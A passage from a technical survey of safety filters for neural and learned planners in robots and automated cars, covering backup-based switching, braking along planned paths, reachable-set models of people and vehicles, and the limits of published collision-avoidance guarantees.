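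If the real machine differs from the model by more than the design allows, it can reach a state from which no valid plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem that permits but penalises constraint violations, so it always has a solution. Its solutions guide the machine back towards states where the original filter works. In the lane example, a car that a strong gust has pushed to 0.93 m would steer back into its lane instead of being left without a command. This helps the car recover but does not restore the original guarantee, because the car has already violated the constraint.

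### Choosing when to switch

The check in the truck example, which allows one more step of the network's plan and then the fallback, is called model predictive shielding. It can be too cautious when a machine must pass through a stretch from which it cannot turn back. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) formally sets out the gatekeeper method, which checks many switching times. Each candidate trajectory follows the planner until a time t_s, then a backup controller into a terminal set. The software simulates the candidates and commits to the best valid one, usually the one with the latest switch. If none is valid, the machine continues with the trajectory it committed to earlier.

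The software searches over only one number, t_s, which is much easier than optimising a whole trajectory. The machine follows the planner exactly until t_s, so its loss relative to the best safe trajectory is at most the penalty for deviating from the plan after t_s. If the plan covers 10 seconds, each second away from it adds a penalty of one unit, and the latest valid switch is at 8 seconds, the loss is at most two units. In a simulated formation flight, Agrawal and Panagou obtained nearly optimal trajectories in 1% of the time a general-purpose optimiser took.

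*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with model predictive shielding and with a barrier function that keeps the machine in states from which the backup controller works. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to reach a goal along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s. The robot is safe in a side pocket or at the goal. On the way to the goal, it has to cross a stretch where it can no longer return to the pocket in time but can still reach the goal. Only gatekeeper looks far enough ahead to establish that crossing is safe. In a second simulation, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and its backup maneuver is a change to another lane.

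| Filter | Planner in control, corridor | Reached the goal | Planner in control, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with backup | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

These averages come from only five trials per scenario, but Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts the planner's input in every state where model predictive shielding does. Checking the switching times in parallel took 1.3 ms per step in the corridor, about the same as model predictive shielding. Gatekeeper's advantage disappears if the search covers too short a time, and all three filters depend on a good backup controller and an accurate model.

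A late switch restricts a network that replans often. After the robot has left the pocket, its safety depends on the rest of the committed trajectory, so it must follow that trajectory unless the network's new plan also passes the check.

Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, also account for disturbances, assuming a bound on them and a known range for uncertain parameters such as air drag. Every committed trajectory has a tube that contains the real motion for all disturbances and parameter values within these limits, and the tube must fit inside the safe set. The first backup trajectory runs to the end of the mission. An optimiser that ignores safety then suggests detours that would reveal more about the drag. The software computes a tube around each detour and commits to one only if its tube is safe and the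 total cost stays within a budget.

In a simulated quadrotor flight, a six-second detour helped to narrow the range of possible drag values by 88%. This shrank the tubes for the rest of the mission, and the total cost fell to 82.5% of that of a robust plan without learning. In a second case with two unknown drag coefficients, the figure was 81.3%. An optimiser, not a neural network, generated the detours, but the check treats them as unverified, so a learned planner could replace the optimiser. Computing a tube takes 0.1 to 1 second, which limits how often a learned planner could submit new plans.

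The proof also needs a condition that Naveed and colleagues state only in part. They require the centre of the detour to rejoin the centre of the backup trajectory. But the end of the detour's tube must also fit inside the backup tube, as with funnels joined end to end, because the machine may be anywhere in the detour's tube when it rejoins.

A planner that produces several plans at once provides more candidates for the safety check. In *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning*, Naveed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) generate a varied set of plans for a robot that gathers measurements. They combine each plan with backup trajectories at several switching times, check all the combinations in parallel and carry out the safe one that scores best on the planning objective. A diffusion planner could generate a similar set by sampling several plans for the same scene.

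### Braking along the planned path

Robot arms that work near people have a simple fallback: slowing to a stop along the planned path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses this fallback in PACS, a safety filter for diffusion and flow-matching policies. These policies output a chunk of several actions at a time. On the real arm, a chunk contained up to 50 actions, and the robot carried out the first six, which took about 0.2 seconds, before the policy produced a new chunk.

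PACS turns these actions into waypoints and computes the fastest trajectory through them within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. A thousand times a second, it checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by braking along the same path. The check compares all the space the arm could occupy with all the space a person could, given bounds on the arm's tracking error, the person's speed and acceleration, and the sensor errors. If the combined motion passes, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it brakes along the last verified path.

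Engineers can choose between two safety rules. Under the stricter one, the arm must be stopped whenever contact is possible. Under the other, it may touch a person if its kinetic energy is below an injury threshold.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on three simulated tasks, with a moving object on the table and 100 runs per task:

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
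| Direct control of the gripper, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS trajectories, filter switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| PACS, no moving contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

In the second row, with the trajectory module on but the filter off, the average success rate was 0.70, so braking did not measurably reduce success. The drop from 0.91 to 0.70 came from the way the robot carried out the actions. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, which matter most in the precise Square task. But the directly controlled robot also carried out eight actions per chunk instead of two, and each lasted half as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conversion errors.

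Planning through a whole chunk of actions mattered. A version that planned a separate trajectory for each action had an average success rate of only 0.41 to 0.44.

A real arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Its average success rate over these three tasks was 0.79 without the filter and 0.80 with it. Without the filter, the robot violated the safety rule in every run and for 56% of the time. The robot violates this rule if it moves too fast while contact is possible, even if it hits no one. With the filter, it never violated the rule. Each combination of task and policy had only 30 runs, too few to rule out a moderate loss of performance from the filter.

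On the real sorting task, PACS had a success rate of 0.80 and a barrier-function filter had a success rate of 0.43. One check took 0.20 ms with PACS and 0.64 ms with the barrier function.

### When a filter leads to unfamiliar states

The poor results of the barrier function support a common objection to safety filters. A filter that pushes the robot away from danger can move it into unfamiliar states, just as the policy's own errors can, and may then have to intervene again. The robot may stay safe but not finish its task. In the sorting experiment, Römer and colleagues plotted the gripper's path over the training data and found that the barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the region the data covered, where the policy struggled to recover. PACS kept the gripper on the policy's own path.

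Braking can itself put a policy in situations unlike its training data if the policy reacts to speed. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policies on the real arm camera images and joint angles but no explicit velocities. In simulation, the policy could infer speed from the gripper's last two positions, but braking made no measurable difference.

The objection applies less to the networks of Hose and colleagues, which were trained on optimal plans for millions of random starting states, so a state reached through the fallback usually resembles one in the training data. Policies trained on a few hundred human demonstrations lack this coverage. Training a policy together with its filter can help, as it did in the maze flights of Findeisen and colleagues when training data was scarce.

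Braking on the path does not always work. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. A robot that stops in front of a fixed obstacle will wait there indefinitely unless the policy finds another route. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave replanning around fixed ones to future work. Where braking is not enough, a filter has to change the path, and how much performance drops depends on how well the policy performs in the new states.

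### Trajectory checks in road vehicles

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for cars on public roads, in which a generative model produces trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer verifies them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned against relying on a single end-to-end model because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by then.

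For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with an end-to-end network that does most of the driving. This is a driver-assistance system, so a person still supervises it. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a design in which a conventional planner and a reasoning model each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). The in-car version of the reasoning model has about two billion parameters, far more than current tools can verify in a feedback loop. At the same event, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting called combinations of rule-based safety constraints and end-to-end networks the mainstream approach.

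Choosing the better of two trajectories gives a weaker guarantee than the induction proof because both may be unsafe, and the car then needs a third option that it has already verified. In describing these systems, the companies do not say whether such a fallback always exists, and none gives a disturbance set or a proved envelope. Waymo's mileage is evidence about its whole system on the roads where it has driven, but does not show how much the validation layer contributes. NVIDIA also has a mathematically defined collision-avoidance rule, the Safety Force Field. To turn such a rule into a proved envelope for a particular car, engineers would still need to bound how far the car can stray from the braking and steering that the rule prescribes.

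## What the guarantee says about collisions with fixed and moving obstacles

A safety envelope only limits where the machine can go, so an engineer also needs limits on where obstacles can be to rule out a collision.

### The composed theorem

Let z(t) be the planned position at time t, and let E(t) be the set of position errors that the envelope allows. B is the space that the machine's body takes up around its reference point, and Oⱼ(t) contains every point that obstacle j could occupy at time t. Suppose that:

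1. The machine starts inside the envelope.
2. Every disturbance lies in W.
3. The model describes the machine correctly, and every command takes effect within the assumed delay.
4. For every obstacle j and every time t until the plan ends at T,

({z(t)} ⊕ E(t) ⊕ B) ∩ Oⱼ(t) = ∅

Then the machine does not collide with anything before time T.

The first three assumptions keep the position error in E(t), so every point of the body lies in the enlarged region on the left. Every point of obstacle j lies in Oⱼ(t). These regions share no point, so the machine and the obstacle cannot touch. Safety after time T depends on the verified fallback.

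Under the theorem, a collision can happen only if at least one assumption fails, so the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails. If disturbances leave W on 0.1% of trips, the sensors miss an obstacle on 0.05%, and the other assumptions always hold, at most 0.15% of trips end in a collision.

### What fails without each assumption

The car from the lane example has an envelope of 0.25 m. If it starts 0.40 m from its reference, it can still be 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.37 m away after one step. Feedback reduces this limit to within 2 cm of 0.25 m after ten steps, but until then the car may be somewhere the software never checked. A wrong estimate of the starting position has the same effect.

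A disturbance outside W can push the car out of the envelope at any time. A modelling error can be worse because it may disable the correction. Suppose a fault limits the steering correction to 0.03 m per step. A steady push of 0.05 m per step then moves the car another 0.02 m outwards at every step, without limit, even though every push lies in W.

Delays matter more at high speed. If a braking command takes effect after 0.3 s instead of the assumed 0.1 s, a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m further before it starts to slow down.

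The fourth assumption has to hold between time steps as well as at them. A drone 0.3 m wide flying at 10 m/s moves 1 m in a tenth of a second, so a thin pole can stand between two positions the software checked. The software therefore has to check the whole region the drone sweeps through. The set B also has to allow for rotation. On a car 4.5 m long, a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6°) moves the corners another 0.22 m sideways.

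### Fixed obstacles

A fixed obstacle occupies the same region at all times, but the machine knows that region only through a map or sensors. Engineers enlarge the obstacle by the largest error in its measured position. Suppose that the car passes a parked van whose side the sensors locate to within 0.10 m. The reference must then stay at least

0.85 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.20 m

from the measured side of the van. The first term is half the car's width, the second is the envelope and the third is the sensing error.

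With a stored map, errors in the car's estimated position and heading shift the computed position of every obstacle relative to the car. For an obstacle 20 m away, a 1° heading error causes a shift of 0.35 m, so a single fixed margin is either too small for distant obstacles or too large for near ones.

The cautious way to handle obstacles missing from the map is to treat all space as occupied until the sensors confirm it is free. The machine must then always be able to stop within the space confirmed free. The guarantee still fails if the sensors report free space where there is an obstacle, and control theory cannot bound how often this happens.

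### People and vehicles as systems with bounded inputs

The region that a moving obstacle could occupy grows with time. The simplest model of a person is a point that can move in any direction at up to a maximum speed v. After t seconds, the person can be anywhere in a disc of radius vt, which the engineer enlarges by the size of the body and the measurement error.

Vehicles cannot change direction so abruptly, so their models usually limit acceleration. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a human-driven car by its position and velocity and compute its reachable set step by step:

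R(k) = A R(k−1) ⊕ B_u U

The set U contains the accelerations the driver might choose, and the matrices A and B_u describe how velocity and acceleration change the state. The initial set R(0) covers the measurement error. The calculation is the same as for the machine's own envelope, except that no feedback limits the set's growth, because the machine does not control the other driver. If accelerations can reach 3 m/s² in any direction, the possible positions extend 1.5 m from the constant-velocity prediction after one second and 24 m after four.

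A robot approaching a person illustrates how the two motions combine. The robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts after 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.35 m and 0.6 s to stop. A person walking at up to 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time. With 0.05 m each for tracking and sensing errors, the required separation is

0.35 + 0.96 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.41 m

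| Robot speed | Time to stop | Robot travels | Person walks | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.35 s | 0.11 m | 0.56 m | 0.77 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.60 s | 0.35 m | 0.96 m | 1.41 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.10 s | 1.20 m | 1.76 m | 3.06 m |

The person's movement accounts for most of the distance in every row. When the robot travels at 1 m/s, each 0.1 s of delay adds 26 cm because the robot and the person both keep moving, while halving the tracking error removes 2.5 cm. A faster computer or better brakes would therefore shorten the distance much more than a more accurate tracking controller.

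The result holds only if the person moves no faster than the assumed walking speed. If the person runs towards the robot at 3 m/s from 1.41 m away, the two can collide after about 0.34 s, while the robot is still moving at about 0.5 m/s.

### Choosing limits for other road users

Physical limits are the safest bounds to assume for other vehicles' motion. Tyre grip, for example, limits how hard a car can brake, and some regulations already include a figure for maximum braking. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) quotes a German rule under which an automated vehicle may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

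Such numbers have a large effect on the distance between cars. Suppose that two cars drive at the same speed v, and the one behind responds after a time ρ and brakes at b. If the car in front can brake at up to b_f, and b_f is at least b, the car behind needs a gap of

vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2b_f)

At 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s², the required gap is 10 m if the car in front brakes no harder than the one behind, and 15 m if the car in front can brake at 10 m/s². If the car in front hits a stationary truck and stops almost at once, which the German rule excludes, the car behind needs nearly 35 m.

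Software can assume that drivers follow traffic rules, for example that oncoming cars stay on their side of a solid line or that drivers give way when they have to. These assumptions remove large parts of the reachable set, but the guarantee no longer covers drivers who break the rules.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets minimum distances for worst-case motion within assumed physical limits and prescribes a "proper response", such as braking, when a distance becomes too small. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) classifies RSS as a behavioural contract, in which each vehicle is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as the others do too, and these guarantees together ensure safety.

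The IEEE 2846 standard specifies which motions of other road users a safety model has to consider in a set of driving scenarios. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard contains only a minimum set of assumptions about motion and leaves refinements, such as how the assumptions should depend on where the vehicle operates, to regulators or manufacturers. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors, and compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

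The working group has since expanded the standard. IEEE (2026) lists a May 2026 amendment that adds scenarios and road users, and a 2025 guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose the relevant assumptions, update them as a scenario unfolds and find numerical values for them.

Two vehicles that each comply with such a standard may still be unsafe together. Li and colleagues show why with a geometric example, which can be adapted to the road. Two of the example cars side by side in the middle of 3.5 m lanes are 1.8 m apart. If the neighbour in the test always stays in the middle of its lane, a car that sometimes drifts 1 m towards it passes the test. But two such cars can drift towards each other and collide. Li and colleagues therefore require a car to be safe with every car that could pass the test, as well as with the test cars themselves. They prove that adding test cars increases the number of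 designs that meet this requirement, because fewer designs pass the basic test and each design has fewer possible partners to be safe with.

### Three meanings of "no collision"

The strongest claim is that the robot and an obstacle never make contact. The composed theorem can support this claim for fixed obstacles if the robot can stop, but usually not for people, because a person can walk into a stationary robot.

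A weaker claim is that no collision happens while the machine is moving. The separation of 1.41 m guarantees only this, because the robot is at rest after 0.6 s but the person may still reach it. The stricter of the two safety rules that Römer and colleagues use gives the same kind of guarantee. Both rules follow the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The energy limit in the more lenient rule depends on the body part, whether the robot's edge is sharp or blunt, and whether the robot could clamp the person against something. Stopping before contact removes most of the danger for a robot arm, but not for a car on a motorway.

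The weakest of these claims, and the one RSS aims at, is that the machine does not cause a collision. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 5 m where the formula requires 15 m, a collision may already be unavoidable. An automated car that responds properly has still kept RSS's rules, even if it then hits the other car. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no permitted input can avoid a failure. If a cut-in puts the car in this set, a safety filter that reacts only afterwards cannot prevent the failure.

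The claims also need different evidence. A count of all collisions can test the first claim, but testing the third requires judging fault in each case. Researchers do not always report which kind of collision they counted.

### Why collisions remained with PC-Diffuser

*PC-Diffuser*, published in March 2026, reports one of the largest reductions in collisions for a learned driving planner. Its filter represents each vehicle as a capsule, a line from the rear to the front thickened to the vehicle's width. When the gap to another vehicle is closing too fast, the filter reduces the car's speed but keeps the network's steering. The planner applies this correction to the car's simulated motion at every denoising step.

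The test used nuPlan, a benchmark based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The researchers took one standard set of scenarios and selected all 68, about 7%, in which the unfiltered planner collided. The collision rate without the filter was therefore 100%, and the filter reduced it to 10.29%, or seven scenarios. Other methods of adding safety to the same planner had collision rates between 74% and 89%, but those percentages fit a total of 70 scenarios rather than 68, so the comparison may not be exact.

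Checking the motion that the car can perform clearly reduced collisions. The collision rate rose to 21% when the researchers replaced the simulated vehicle motion with a version that ignored the dynamics, and it was 17% when they corrected only the finished plan. The filter also raised the driving score from 0.83 to 0.88 on the full set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a separate set of hard scenarios, so it did not reduce collisions by making the car too cautious to drive. The score falls to zero for a serious at-fault collision, so the filter probably did not cause many new collisions of that kind.

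The paper includes a proof that the filter keeps the car in the safe set, yet seven collisions remained. The assumptions behind the proof leave several ways for this to happen:

- The filter compares the car's motion with one predicted trajectory for each neighbour. If a neighbour does something else, the check has covered the wrong region.
- The formula for how fast the gap changes includes only the car's own speed. The proof argues that the car can always satisfy the constraint by choosing a speed of zero, since the gap then stops shrinking. That is true only if the neighbour is stationary. If a neighbour approaches at 6 m/s and the constraint allows the gap to shrink by at most 4 m/s, stopping is not enough.
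- The proof allows the speed to change instantly. Going from 10 m/s to zero in a tenth of a second would take 100 m/s² of braking.
- When the software cannot satisfy all constraints, it relaxes them using slack variables. This ensures that it always produces a plan, but not that the plan is safe.
- The proof needs a unique pair of closest points on the two vehicles' lines. Two cars side by side in parallel lanes have many such pairs.

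The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to the simulator, whose vehicles sometimes "unnaturally swarm the ego vehicle from all directions". This is plausible for some of the seven cases, because the simulated drivers follow a simple car-following rule. But the paper does not analyze the cases individually, and a wrong prediction or a relaxed constraint could also have caused them. To separate these explanations, one could check whether a safe plan existed at the start of each scenario for every motion the neighbouring vehicles could make. If it did, the collision was avoidable.

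Slow computation also makes the method hard to use on a real car. Correcting every denoising step takes five times as long as running the planner alone and yields two plans per second. At 10 m/s the car travels 5 m between plans, and the required separation must account for this delay.

### Whether worst-case prediction freezes the vehicle

Replacing the predicted trajectories with reachable sets would close the first of these gaps. The main objection is that the robot might then hardly move. In the separation example, it needs 0.26 m of clearance even at very low speed, because a person can cover 0.16 m before the robot reacts and the errors add 0.10 m. In a crowd too dense to leave that clearance, the robot cannot move at all. Zheng and colleagues cite 2010 work by Trautman and Krause that named this the "Frozen Robot Problem".

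Cars have the same problem. If a driver in the next lane may swerve at 3 m/s², the other car can close a 1.8 m gap in 1.1 s. A car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 s to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so under that assumption it could never safely drive alongside another car. In practice, engineers have to assume that drivers usually stay in their lanes, which leaves open what happens when one does not.

*Contingency planning* reduces unnecessary caution by preparing a separate continuation for each possible development. Suppose an automated car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and an oncoming car may turn across its path. The automated car needs 7.25 m to stop, including the distance it covers during a 0.1 s delay. If it has to commit to one trajectory that is safe whether or not the other car turns, it must start slowing down at least 20 m before the junction to avoid harsh braking. With contingency planning,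 it can keep its speed for another 12.75 m, as long as it has one continuation that crosses the junction and one that stops. By then, the other driver may have made their intention clear, but if not, the car must brake.

In the formulation by Zheng and colleagues, all branches share the same inputs until the car can tell which case applies. Probabilities affect each branch's weight in the cost, but even unlikely branches must satisfy the safety constraints. The guarantee covers only the branches that the designer included. Some systems drop a branch once the predicted probability that it will not happen passes a threshold. If that threshold is 95%, a correctly calibrated predictor can be wrong in up to one in twenty of these decisions, and the proof does not cover those cases.

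Yang and colleagues combine contingency planning with reachable sets that adapt to each driver. They start with a deliberately small set of accelerations, up to 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it, and enlarge the set whenever they observe an acceleration outside it. The planner then optimises two trajectories that share their first five steps of 0.08 s. One avoids each neighbour's predicted path at constant velocity, and the other avoids each neighbour's whole reachable set.

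They tested this on a scenario from recorded motorway traffic in which a car changes lanes, pauses and then suddenly cuts in:

| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity prediction only | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Accelerations up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| Adaptive sets with contingency plan | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

The adaptive planner was 23% faster than the worst-case planner and only 3% slower than the planner that trusted its predictions. It also braked and steered more smoothly. But much of this advantage depends on good sensors, because with the noise covariance ten times as large, the adaptive planner's average speed fell to 15.9 m/s, about the same as the worst-case planner's.

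The zero collision rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from 33 runs of one scenario, three at each of 11 starting distances. Even if the runs were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

The theorem guarantees safety only if every neighbour's acceleration stays in the learned set and updates are more than four seconds apart. A sudden cut-in is the kind of event that triggers an update, so the guarantee lapses when it is most needed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are conditional on the learned sets. Including the largest possible accelerations from the start would restore the worst-case guarantee, but it would give up the benefit of learning because the learned sets never shrink. The proof also requires trajectory curves of order 50 for a 50-step plan, while the simulations used curves of order 10. Yang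 and colleagues expect the proof to extend to simpler curves joined together.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, keep the worst-case assumptions and make the planner anticipate them. They study road users the car cannot see. They cite three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024, in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid the other road user. Only minor injuries were reported.

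The software tracks where a hidden vehicle could be. If the car's sensors showed a stretch of road to be empty one second ago, and hidden vehicles can drive at up to 20 m/s, a vehicle can have moved at most 20 m into that stretch from its edges. The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps only branches that avoid collisions if events unfold as predicted and no hidden vehicle appears. The car must also be able to stop safely from the end of each branch kept, whatever the visible and hidden vehicles do within their limits.

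In a simulation, a car approaches the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, and its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. It can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. To stop within 15 m, it can drive at no more than about 11.3 m/s. Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners, with and without a stationary car behind the crest:

- The planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time for the stationary car.
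- The same planner with a safety filter stopped in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty. It then accelerated until the filter intervened again.
- The contingency planner slowed down smoothly before the crest. It stopped in time when the stationary car was there and needed no emergency braking when the road was empty.

The filter and the contingency planner used the same worst-case assumptions, so the harsh braking came from a planner that did not account for the filter. This answers only part of the objection, because the contingency planner still has to slow down for a car that usually isn't there, though by no more than the limited view requires.

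The test involved a single lane and only speed control, which is much simpler than a busy junction. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the sensors detect everything in their line of sight. They suggest relaxing this assumption by also treating a small margin around the edge of the visible area as hidden. That would cover errors at the edge, but not a pedestrian the sensors miss in plain view.
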